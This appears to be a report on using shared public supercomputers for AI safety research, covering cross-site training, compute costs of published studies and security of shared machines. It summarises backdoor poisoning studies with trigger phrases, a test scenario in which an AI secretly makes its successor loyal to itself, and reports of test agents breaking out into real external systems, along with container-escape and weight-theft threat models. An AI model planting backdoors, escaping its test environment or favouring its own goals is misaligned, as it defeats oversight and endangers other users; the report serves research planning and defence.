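Even when all the machines start on time, they rarely finish a round together. With 64 nodes each, Aurora processed more than 2,100 chemistry examples a second and Polaris about 250. Part of the difference comes from memory. Perlmutter has two versions of the same Nvidia chip, one with 80 gigabytes of memory and one with 40. The 80-gigabyte version was over four times as fast because the 40-gigabyte chips spent much more time exchanging data with one another.

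Teams can reduce idle time by giving faster machines more work. In one of Palanciyan and colleagues' tests, Snellius finished its share 127 seconds before LUMI and sat idle for 75% of the phase. When the researchers had Snellius process more text in each step, its idle time fell to 8%. This works only while speeds are predictable, so teams have to measure each machine first and adjust the shares if anything changes.

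Google's newer method deals with slow sites automatically. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the server waits for a minimum number of sites, allows a short grace period if there is time to spare, and updates the model without the rest. It gives each site's change a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

A site that handles twice as many tokens in the same number of steps therefore counts four times as much. A site that misses the update keeps training and catches up later.

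This also limits the damage from hardware failures. The Google team simulated 150,000 chips that each fail once a year on average, somewhat more often than the earlier estimate for Alps. The chips spent 88% of their time on useful work when tightly linked in one group, and 98% when split into eight separate groups. A public pool would have far fewer chips, so it would gain less. The bigger benefit for a pool is that one centre can close for maintenance without stopping the others.

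In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) replace the joint exchange with one in which each site swaps updates with randomly chosen partners. Their results were competitive with DiLoCo's. This method might suit a pool in which some links are much faster than others.

Different brands of chip are a smaller problem than different speeds. The weapons laboratories ran the same training program on Nvidia and AMD chips, and it scaled well on both up to 32 nodes. Someone still has to install and test the software at each centre.

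### Firewalls and slow transfers

Public centres restrict their machines' outside connections in different ways. Snellius lets its computing nodes open outside connections directly, while LUMI routes them through a shared address. Frontier allows only web traffic through an intermediary, which cuts off long-lasting connections, so the team had to rewrite the exchange as a series of short web requests. At the weapons laboratories, programs on the login computers handle the exchange through encrypted tunnels. Li and colleagues found that some facilities don't let users start jobs with another institution's credentials. A pool could save each new team weeks of work by getting its centres to agree on one approved method.

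Cable speed may not be the main limit on transfers between supercomputers. In a test with two groups of chips on LUMI, each group sent and received about 1.4 gigabytes per round. This took about 95 seconds, a rate of only about a quarter of a gigabit per second. Some of the delay came from the software, which packed the model as 310 separate pieces. At that rate, each exchange of a 70-billion-parameter model would take over two and a half hours.

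For the small model, less frequent exchanges fixed this. Exchanges and checkpoint saving took 32% of the time with rounds of 100 steps, but only 6% with rounds of 1,000. By these timings, 20,000 steps would still take about 10 hours, nearly twice as long as on Snellius alone.

The server also needs enough memory to combine several copies of the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each copy takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Kotevska and colleagues say memory was the first bottleneck they met, because the laboratories ran the server on login computers that many people share. They solved it by compressing the copies and reading them in pieces.

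Distance itself causes little trouble. A signal took about a third of a second to travel from the European server to Frontier and back, which is negligible if the sites exchange data every few minutes.

### Reinforcement learning tolerates distance better

In reinforcement learning, many machines can generate attempts at tasks while another trains the model on the scored results.

This division suits distant sites because the machines that generate attempts don't need to combine gradients. They receive a copy of the model and send back text, which is much smaller. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model produces 10,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each, and the training site needs 8 bytes per token, 4 to identify it and 4 for the probability the model gave it. That comes to 400 megabytes, which a 1-gigabit-per-second link carries in about 3 seconds.

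Sending out the updated model takes longer. It is 140 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to send on the same link, or about 2 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Generating the attempts takes about 20 GPU-hours at 10% utilisation, or 18 minutes on 64 GPUs. The machines can keep generating attempts with the old model while the new one arrives. Attempts from a slightly outdated model are usually still useful, and the training site can give less weight to any that are too old or discard them.

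Job queues are also less of a problem. A node with four large GPUs can hold the model and start generating attempts as soon as the node is free, without waiting for the other sites. A slow machine contributes fewer attempts but doesn't hold up the fast ones. If a job ends early, the team loses only that job's unfinished attempts.

The training site still needs a block of closely linked chips, and the Apertus engineers found that the software is immature even on one machine. Different chips may also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text, which can make training less stable. Even so, a pool trying a joint project would do better to start with reinforcement learning than with training a large model from scratch.

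### When is it worth joining sites?

Many safety studies don't need several supercomputers to train one model together. The team from Toronto, London and Tokyo in the earlier example wants ten models of 7 billion parameters, and each fits easily on 128 GPUs. One site could train five and another site the other five. Each site needs one copy of the training text, about 2 terabytes, which takes 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits a second. After that, the sites don't need to exchange anything until the models are finished.

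If the team instead split each model between the two sites, every model would need over 1,000 exchanges between them, and each site would move about 37 terabytes per model. The ten models would still take at least as many GPU-hours in total, so the team would finish no sooner. Splitting a finished model to test it wouldn't save time either, because each site can test its own copy on a share of the questions.

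Independent jobs also make experiments easier to interpret. DiLoCo changes how a model learns, so a team that used it for only one of two models couldn't tell whether a difference between them came from the filtered text or from the training method. Training both models of each pair on the same machine is still sensible, because differences in chips or software might have a small effect.

Joining sites makes more sense for a model that would take too long to train on any one machine, but even then the gain can be modest. Suppose a pool offers a tenth each of JUPITER, ABCI 3.0 and Isambard-AI to a team that wants to repeat the training of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model. At 40% utilisation, JUPITER's share alone would take 78 days. All three shares together would take 53 days if the distance between sites caused no slowdown. The team could get the same speed from 15% of JUPITER, without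 the extra engineering. Trading hours among the centres would be simpler and would let a large project get all its time in one place.

That leaves two good reasons to join sites. The data may be unable to leave its site, as at the weapons laboratories, or a team may have small awards on different machines that nobody will exchange for a larger one. Palanciyan and colleagues had the second case in mind, and describe the benefit of their system as "operational rather than competitive". Such a team should first train a small model across all the sites and compare it with one trained on a single machine, because a badly tuned joint run could use up all the awards and still produce the worse model.

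## How much computing does safety research use?

Most published safety experiments need much less computing than the largest public awards provide. Testing or adjusting a small model takes a few GPU-hours, while training one from scratch takes roughly 15,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours. A study that trained 72 models needed about 177,000 GPU-hours, an eighth of the largest award open to outside researchers in the UK in 2026. However, researchers design experiments to fit the computing available to them, so published work is a poor guide to what they would do with more.

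The researchers reported some of the figures below. The rest are calculated with the earlier formulas, assuming H100-class chips at 40% utilisation in training and 10% when a model answers test questions. Both kinds of figure mostly leave out failed attempts and trial runs, so the earlier advice to request double also applies here.

### Testing a model by running it

The tests that need the least computing are lists of short questions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how training text about AI affects a model's behaviour. Their test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. One action is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the AI's developers want. In one question, an AI designing its successor can secretly make the new system loyal to the current AI's goals.

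The team put every question in eight formats, in case the wording or the order of the answers affected the results. That makes about 33,000 prompts per model. At 300 tokens each, a 7-billion-parameter model could process them in under half an hour on one GPU.

Agents use far more computing. If a team gives an agent 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, and each attempt takes 200,000 tokens, the total is a billion tokens. With Llama 3 405B, that takes the 2,300 GPU-hours calculated earlier, plus idle time.

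Testing a closed model through its developer's service uses hardly any public computing, because the model runs on the company's chips. The research team's computer only sends the questions and scores the answers, which a laptop can often do. A supercomputer credited in a trade article with testing a commercial chatbot may therefore have done very little computing, unless the company handed over the model's parameters.

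### Holding a trillion parameters

The largest open-weight models have around a trillion parameters, and a team that wants to test one has to fit it into the memory of its chips. The GPU in each of Isambard-AI's GH200 superchips has 96 gigabytes. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the model takes up 2,000 gigabytes:

2,000 ÷ 96 = 20.8, so at least 21 chips

| Bits per parameter | Size of the model (gigabytes) | Minimum GH200 chips | Whole nodes of four |
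|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 | 21 | 6 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 500 | 6 | 2 |

Six nodes leave about 300 gigabytes for the text the model is working on, enough for modest use. Software often splits a model most easily over 8, 16 or 32 chips, so a team may need 32 chips for the 16-bit version. On ABCI 3.0, whose chips have more memory, two servers could hold it.

Using 24 chips for two weeks takes about 8,100 GPU-hours, which fits within the 10,000 of a UK Gateway award. A small team could therefore study a very large open-weight model on public hardware. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* puts the price of a GH200 at around £25,000, so buying 24 would cost about £600,000.

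Further training of all the model's parameters takes much more memory. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter because, alongside each parameter, it stores a correction, a more precise copy and two running averages. That comes to 16,000 gigabytes, or at least 167 chips. Many teams avoid this by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, which takes little more memory than running the model.

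### Studying a model's internals

Research on a model's internals can use a lot of storage as well as computing. The best-documented example is *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of tools that Google DeepMind built for Google's Gemma 2 models.

The tools are sparse autoencoders. While a language model reads a token, each layer produces a list of a few thousand numbers, x. Single numbers in this list rarely mean anything on their own. An autoencoder turns the list into a much longer one, f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original:

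f = σ(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt x = W₂f + b₂

Here σ sets any entry below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the tables W₁ and W₂, the offsets b₁ and b₂ and the thresholds to reduce this total:

(squared error of the rebuilt x) + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

A higher λ gives fewer non-zero entries but a less accurate copy. The researchers hope each entry then corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tendency to flatter.

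Training one autoencoder takes little computing. A version with 131,000 entries, for a layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, has about 940 million parameters and trains on 8 billion tokens. The formula gives 32 GPU-hours. Lieberum and colleagues processed each batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight older Google chips, or 24 hours in total. Together, those chips have about the same peak speed as one H100, so the formula and the measurement agree well after adjusting for the team's higher utilisation of 51%.

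The whole project was much larger because the team covered every layer of two models, part of a third, and several settings of λ. The team trained over 2,000 autoencoders and used more than 20% of the computing that went into GPT-3, the 2020 language model. The project therefore used at least 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 44,000 GPU-hours.

The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal numbers to disk, which would fill 90% of Isambard-AI's 25 petabytes of storage. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes, over four times Isambard-AI's capacity, and trained more than a trillion autoencoder parameters. If each autoencoder trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, as in the first project, training took roughly 17,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours, not counting the time needed to run the Gemma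 models.

Storing the numbers made sense at Google, where Lieberum and colleagues found it at least ten times cheaper than producing them again. On a public machine, storage may be harder to get than computing time. Running 8 billion tokens through the 9-billion-parameter model takes about 100 GPU-hours, a small part of most awards, but few projects could get petabytes of fast disk. This is another reason to process the numbers as the model produces them. Bristol is adding a large data store beside Isambard-AI, which should help.

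Few teams need to repeat this work, since Google DeepMind has published both sets of tools. Its *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has "deprioritized fundamental research" on tools of this kind. The operators of a pool should therefore expect many small projects that use existing autoencoders, at a few GPU-hours each, and only occasionally one that builds a new set.

### Fine-tuning a model to show a fault

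Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small amount of chosen text. Researchers use it to deliberately create a fault they can study.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) used it to plant backdoors, which are hidden faults that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

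At 500 tokens per example, the largest of these runs would take about two GPU-hours. The team did five runs per setting, so all the experiments together probably took a few hundred GPU-hours at most. It also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, which used no public computing.

Another of their experiments saved computing time by starting from a half-trained model. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The team took a 6.9-billion-parameter version at its halfway point and trained it for 100 more steps on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Those steps take six GPU-hours with Pythia's usual batch of about 2 million tokens, while repeating the first half of training would have taken over 4,000 GPU-hours.

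O'Brien and colleagues tested their own filtering method by trying to restore the filtered knowledge through fine-tuning. Their longest attempt used 300 million tokens and took about nine GPU-hours.

### Training small models from scratch

Training a model from scratch takes thousands of times more computing than these attacks. The filtering study's 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 15,600 GPU-hours each, by the team's count. Filtering the text took a day and a half on 80 H100s, which is 2,880 GPU-hours, or 18% of a training run. The part of the filtering that used a small AI classifier needed less than 1% as much arithmetic as training a model.

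This is probably because the filter first searches every document for keywords, which runs on CPUs and leaves the GPUs idle. A centre that charges for idle GPUs would charge for all of that time. The keyword search would suit a machine like the CPU-only part of MareNostrum 5.

Tice and colleagues trained models of the same design and report using about 20,000 GPU-hours for each, 28% more. They tested whether training a model on a lot of text about badly behaved AI makes it behave badly too. They compared four versions that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of the versions, extra documents made up about 1% of the training text. The team had other AI models write these documents to match some of the test questions but not others.

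| Training text | Misaligned choices on matching questions | Misaligned choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and most of the benefit lasted through later training. When the team also told the finished models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with good examples made the misaligned choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version.

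The ordinary version needed little computing because Tice and colleagues started from a model that O'Brien's team had published, which saved about 18,000 GPU-hours. The three new versions took about 60,000 GPU-hours in total. The team didn't have the resources to train each version several times with different random starting points, so it doesn't know exactly how much the scores vary by chance. Training all four versions three times each would take 240,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the largest British award. The gap between 45% and 9% is probably too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 45% to 51% could be.

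In the same study, the team also got most of the effect with far less computing. They took a model that had finished its main training and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them about well-behaved AI. After all later training, this version made the misaligned choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such text throughout. Based on the team's GPU-hours per run, the extra billion tokens took about 36 GPU-hours instead of 20,000. Other researchers can now use this method to test different kinds of text on a Gateway award. However, the team needed the larger runs to show that the shorter method works nearly as well.

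### Seventy-two poisoned models

The main experiment by Souly and colleagues needed the most computing of the studies here. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. To test this, the team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, usually on 20 tokens per parameter. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the text and trained each combination of model size and document count three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, which brought the total to 72 models.

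Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of them in the training text, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the larger model's training text. A hundred documents weren't enough at any size.

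The paper's main text doesn't give GPU-hours, but the sizes and token counts are enough to calculate them:

| Parameters | Models trained | GPU-hours per model | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 27 | 15 to 61 | 1,000 |
| 2 billion | 27 | 170 to 670 | 10,600 |
| 7 billion | 9 | 4,100 | 37,000 |
| 13 billion | 9 | 14,200 | 128,000 |

The nine largest models account for nearly three-quarters of the 177,000 GPU-hours. Without them, the experiment would have fitted within 50,000 GPU-hours, but it would have provided weaker evidence about large models.

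### Reinforcement learning experiments

Small studies differ most from what companies do in their use of reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues left it out to keep their setup simple and to save computing for training from scratch. A team that wanted to include it could need a large computing award.

In the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model needed about 20 GPU-hours to generate 10,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each. Training on those attempts takes about 20 more GPU-hours at 30% utilisation, so a run of 200 rounds takes 8,000. If the team compares three kinds of scoring, with three runs of each, the total is about 70,000 GPU-hours.

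The GPU-hours needed rise in proportion to how long the agents work. With attempts of 50,000 tokens, the same experiment would take about 700,000 GPU-hours, which is half the largest British award and almost twice the maximum for a EuroHPC AI for Science award. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it would take about 70,000 GPU-hours. But a small model may be unable to do the tasks at all, and a model learns little from its scores on a task if it never succeeds.

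### Testing remedies

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to fix ten known alignment failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and shared the result.

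Each trial took about half an hour of training on one H200. Across all runs the agents proposed 1,601 methods, so training took about 800 GPU-hours if every method used its full half hour. Scoring the models may have taken a similar amount. The agents ran on Claude, a closed model, which cost about $4 an hour in fees, or at most $9,600 for the ten main searches. Those fees were probably more than the cost of the H200s.

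The best methods reduced all ten faults on a test the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. After searching for an average of 6.4 hours, the agents had methods that beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. That comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150.

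The remedies may also have harmed the models, which became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The automatic check for lost ability didn't reject these methods because its test sets were too small to confidently detect drops below about 11 to 13 points. Adding more test questions would have taken very little computing.

Chen and colleagues also ran week-long searches on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, using 12 agents per search. If every agent had an eight-GPU server to itself, each search took about 16,000 GPU-hours, 20 times the total for the small models.

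Automated research could considerably raise demand for public computing. Human researchers leave chips idle between experiments, but a thousand agents that each kept one GPU busy all year would use 8.8 million GPU-hours, or 18% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. A shared pool would need a rule for handling this demand before automated researchers could submit jobs.

### Which studies ran on public machines?

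Three of these studies thank a British public machine, but none says that its most expensive training took place there.

| Study | Public machine thanked | Work done on it |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | "Isambard compute cluster" | Attacks on the filtered models |
| Souly and colleagues | Baskerville | Training and testing the Pythia models |
| Souly and colleagues | Isambard-AI | Not stated |
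| Tice and colleagues | Isambard, through the Bristol centre | Not stated |
| Lieberum and colleagues | None (Google's own chips) | – |
| Chen and colleagues | None | – |

The filtering study trained its models under a commercial contract. Its acknowledgements credit the Met Office and GW4, a group of four universities that includes Bristol, for the Isambard cluster. Both organisations were partners in earlier Isambard machines, so the attacks may have run on one of those instead of Isambard-AI.

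The University of Bristol presents the poisoning study as a highlight of Isambard-AI's first year. The study used the machine, but perhaps not for the 72 models. Javier Rando of Anthropic and ETH Zurich carried out that part with advice from two colleagues at Anthropic, which suggests that it ran on Anthropic's chips. The Pythia experiments ran on Baskerville, a smaller public machine in Birmingham. There isn't enough evidence to count the 177,000 GPU-hours as public computing.

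The other AI Security Institute study that the university highlights, on depictions of AI, is almost certainly the one by Tice and colleagues. Geodesic Research, a small group in Cambridge, led the study, and only one of its six authors worked at the institute, so it is good evidence that outside safety researchers can get time on Isambard. Even if the study's three new models were all trained on Isambard-AI, they would have used the equivalent of just 11 hours of the whole machine.

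### How the studies fit the awards

The next table lists awards for non-commercial researchers. The EuroHPC range of 80,000 to 360,000 GPU-hours assumes nodes with four GPUs.

| Work | GPU-hours | Basis | Smallest award that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack on a filtered model | 9 | Calculated | UK Gateway |
| 1,601 remedies on small models | 800 | Calculated from reported times | UK Gateway |
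| A trillion-parameter model, kept for two weeks | 8,100 | Calculated | UK Gateway |
| One 6.9-billion-parameter model | 15,600 to 20,000 | Reported | UK AI Open Access |
| The Gemma Scope tools | 44,000 | Calculated | UK AI Open Access |
| Three models with different text about AI | 60,000 | Reported | UK AI Open Access |
| Nine reinforcement learning runs, short tasks | 70,000 | Calculated for an invented case | UK AI Open Access |
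| 72 poisoned models | 177,000 | Calculated | EuroHPC AI for Science |
| Nine reinforcement learning runs, long tasks | 700,000 | Calculated for an invented case | UK AI Open Access |

The awards are large enough for all of this work, but there is a gap in their sizes. A Gateway project is limited to 15,000 GPU-hours, and the smallest Open Access award was 50,000. The simplest useful experiment of this kind compares two 6.9-billion-parameter models and takes 31,000 to 40,000 GPU-hours. The team would have to add more models to qualify for the larger award, or use smaller models to stay within the Gateway limit. A shared pool could fill the gap with awards of 20,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours.

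A few hundred chips are enough for nearly everything in the table. On 256 GPUs, the 72 poisoned models would take 29 days, and the three models in the AI-text study would take about 10 days. Gemma Scope, the poisoning study and those three models total 281,000 GPU-hours, which all of Isambard-AI could supply in just over two days.

### Do small-scale results carry over?

Some of these studies suggest that researchers can learn about much larger models from small experiments. The poisoning attack needed the same number of documents across a twentyfold range of model sizes. The automated researchers' remedies also worked on models several times larger than the ones used to develop them.

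A researcher who ran the poisoning study on only one small model could have assumed that attacking a larger model takes the same percentage of poisoned text, which would have made large models look much safer than they are. The team found that this assumption was wrong only because it trained models of several sizes. A pool should therefore favour experiments that repeat a test at three or four sizes over those that produce one bigger model.

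At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model takes 6 × parameters × 20 × parameters operations, or 120 × parameters², so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times the computing.

| Parameters | GPU-hours for one model | Share of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 14,200 | 0.03% |
| 70 billion | 413,000 | 0.9% |
| 400 billion | 13.5 million | 28% |

The largest British award could therefore provide enough computing to train three poisoned models with 70 billion parameters each, five times the size of the largest model in the series. A 400-billion-parameter model would take almost ten such awards. Training from scratch becomes unrealistic for a safety team on a shared public machine somewhere between those two sizes.

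Some faults may not appear in small models. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't use tools or reason over long texts, so the test shows which of two actions a model picks, not whether it could carry out a harmful plan. They had to choose between several weak models and fewer strong ones that might fake good behaviour or sabotage a task. With ten times the computing, they might have studied both.

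Their results also changed between stages of training. The model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI behaved worst of the four at first. After further training to turn it from a raw model into an assistant, it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. Because the finding reversed within one small model, researchers should be careful about applying it to a commercial model that has gone through much longer training of a different kind.

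Chen and colleagues expect a related problem with long tasks. Their agents could try hundreds of remedies because each trial took half an hour. But some failures may appear only when an AI system works for days, and researchers may need many runs of that length to see them reliably. Public supercomputers could help by running existing models, without training new ones. Running ten copies of a trillion-parameter open-weight model for two weeks, on 24 chips each, would take about 81,000 GPU-hours, and each copy could run many agents at once. Queues and internet restrictions at public centres would be a bigger obstacle than the number of chips.

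More computing won't settle every question of this kind. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of safety research have no clear test of success, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Judging whether a result from a small model will hold at the frontier seems to lack such a test. A pool that runs thousands of small experiments would still need experienced people to decide which results to trust.

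Most of the useful safety research published now fits on hundreds of chips, but this is limited evidence of how much computing useful work needs, because few researchers have had more. A large shared pool would be most useful for projects that need between 100,000 and about a million GPU-hours. That is enough for repeated runs, a few models of up to 70 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning on long tasks. Researchers still could not study faults that arise only in the largest training runs. Even 1% of the computing used for Grok 4 is about 3.5 million GPU-hours, two and a half times the largest British award.

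Correcting faults in a frontier model may take surprisingly little computing, though. In their last experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual safety training. Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training examples in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The score covers only the ten faults that the experiment targeted, so it doesn't show that the model was nearly as safe overall. A public supercomputer could probably have run this work, but only Anthropic had the model's parameters.

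## Can shared machines hold sensitive models and experiments?

A shared public supercomputer is a good place for open-weight models, because their parameters are already public. Companies have good reason to keep their closed models off such a machine, since thousands of people run their own programs there. Experiments on AI agents can run on it if the agents have no route to the internet or to other users' work. Foreign researchers can often log in, but one employed in China would face far more checks than one employed in Canada.

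Shared machines need different protections against theft, escaping agents and the risks posed by foreign users. Storing a company's model parameters securely wouldn't stop an agent from attacking a website, and checking passports wouldn't stop a hacker with a stolen login.

### Protecting a model's parameters from theft

Anyone who steals a closed model's weights (its parameters) can run it without the company's safeguards or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It also defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should be able to stop. RAND didn't rate public supercomputers, so the last column is a judgement based on its requirements.

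| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it needs | Could a shared public machine reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two-step login, access logs, regular updates | Yes |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Guarded building, encrypted transfers, outside security tests | Probably, with effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal insiders | Few people with access, dedicated devices, two independent layers of defence | Only in a separate partition |
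| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | Only with separate hardware |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Defences against attackers years ahead of public knowledge | No |

SL3 is the hard step for a shared machine. RAND's main advice at that level is to reduce the attack surface, the number of places where an attacker can look for a weakness. A public supercomputer has many such places by design. Most of Isambard-AI's 4,000 or more users would never have permission to open a company's files, but a fault in the shared network, storage or operating system might let one of them open the files anyway.

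The SL4 limit on outgoing data can get in the way of research. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy the 2 terabytes of a trillion-parameter model in 27 minutes. If hardware limited the output to 1 megabyte a second, the theft would take 23 days, and the guards would have time to notice it. One megabyte a second is plenty for text answers, but one layer of Llama 3 405B produces about 33 kilobytes of activations per token. A researcher studying the model's internals could export that layer's activations for only 30 tokens a second, and so would have to analyze them inside the protected area.

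SL5 is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first revision of a detailed standard for that level, appeared only in 2026.

### The break-ins of May 2020

Public centres have already had a serious security failure that crossed borders. In May 2020 at least a dozen European supercomputers shut down after attacks, according to the BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*. Edinburgh took ARCHER, then the UK's national machine, offline on 11 May, and five German machines closed the same day. SecurityWeek reported that Jülich's JUWELS was also affected. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* cites a German journalist who counted at least nine machines attacked in Germany and said that in at least one case the attackers had "root" access, which gives full control of a computer.

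The attackers moved between centres with stolen logins for SSH, the usual way to reach a supercomputer remotely. SSH users can log in with a pair of keys instead of a password. They put the public key on each machine and keep the private key, ideally locked with a passphrase. But the software lets users leave the passphrase blank, and a centre can't tell whether they have. Other files in a user's account list the machines they have visited and how to connect to them, so an attacker who finds an unlocked key may also find where to use it.

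Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, describes how the attack reached the University of Bath, where he led the response. Bath's machine had about 400 users, some with accounts at other centres. The university took it offline on 13 May and reopened it nine days later without knowing how the attackers had gained root access. Davenport says the method still wasn't publicly known in June 2026.

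The attackers' motive is disputed. A European security team said they wanted to mine cryptocurrency. In a statement in The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020), the University of Edinburgh called reports of mining at ARCHER incorrect and said it had found no sign that anyone's data was affected. Davenport suspects that mining may have been camouflage, in which case the attackers could have wanted something more valuable than processor time, though nobody has shown what that was.

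An international pool would give many more people accounts on several machines, and such accounts helped the 2020 attack spread. The pool would also need a better way to warn operators of attacks. By Davenport's account, word of the danger went from Jülich to Cray's German office, then to Cray's British office, and only then to ARCHER's operators. Bath's incident emails went to spam folders.

### Isambard-AI's defences

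The login system that McIntosh-Smith and colleagues designed for Isambard-AI would make the 2020 method harder to repeat. Users sign in through their own university or employer, and the system issues an SSH certificate, a digital pass signed by an authority that the machine trusts. The design requires two-step login and certificates that expire, so a stolen certificate soon stops working. The system wouldn't help much against someone who controls a user's laptop while the user is logged in, or who finds another route to root access.

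The machine's network hardware labels each packet of data and keeps separate groups' traffic apart. Users can't see or change the labels, and the storage servers don't run users' programs. Drawings of the site show a 4.2-metre fence, cameras and vehicle barriers.

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues wanted to protect against corporate espionage and "sponsored hackers", which would require SL3 or SL4 security. But their 2024 paper describes the software separation between groups as "soft", with harder isolation planned.

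The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* are more cautious than the machine's design. Users may not do work classified above OFFICIAL, the lowest of the British government's three levels. They may handle the more sensitive material within that level if they apply suitable controls themselves. The centre doesn't back up users' data, and the university limits its liability to £1,000 in most cases. RAND cites an estimate of nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, so no company would put a comparable model there on those terms. A company with such a model would want a separate contract and a separate part of the machine.

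### Secure partitions

British researchers are building secure partitions on shared supercomputers, mainly for medical data. A trusted research environment is a closed system in which approved people analyse sensitive records and staff check anything taken out. Madge, of the Alan Turing Institute, points out that supercomputers are shared and have few controls on data going in or out, while most secure environments lack powerful chips.

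The institute leads FRIDGE, a project with University College London, Cambridge and Bristol to combine the two (DARE UK, *FRIDGE unlocking AI supercomputing for secure sensitive data research*). The project extends an existing secure environment's rules to a section of the supercomputer (O'Reilly 2026, *FRIDGE*). The organisation responsible for the data still controls who sees it, while the computing centre looks after the machine.

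DARE UK's *Research Exemplars* describes a follow-on project that will try this on Dawn and Isambard-AI with heart scans, breast cancer samples and brain images. It isn't yet a routine service. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* still lists trusted research environments among the services expected through the national access portal.

For safety research, a partition like this would suit text about biological threats, unpublished test questions, or an open-weight model that a team has stripped of its safeguards, all of which need protection from careless copying and from other users snooping. A medical partition wouldn't necessarily be secure enough for a frontier company's model weights, because hospitals' rules weren't written to keep out a foreign intelligence service.

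### Keeping agents inside the test

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Some of the tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, so a supercomputing centre can't rely on a team's word that its test is sealed.

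On a shared machine, an escaped agent could also reach other scientists' jobs and files without using the internet. Agents usually run commands inside a container, which shares the host computer's operating system. Isambard-AI's 2024 design gives groups of users whole physical nodes, with no virtual machine in between. An agent that broke out of its container would be on the physical node itself, with access to its network connections and any passwords stored there.

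The simplest precaution is to separate the model from its tools. A language model only produces text, which another program turns into actions. The supercomputer could run the model and send its text to a small group of virtual machines elsewhere, which would hold copies of the websites and programs the agent needs. If the agent wrecked one of these machines, the team could delete it. The link back to the supercomputer would carry only text.

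The nodes that run the model should still have no outgoing internet connection, no login keys and no access to other projects' storage. Before the test starts, someone outside the team should try to break out of those nodes. The centre must also be able to stop the job immediately, which Bristol's terms already allow.

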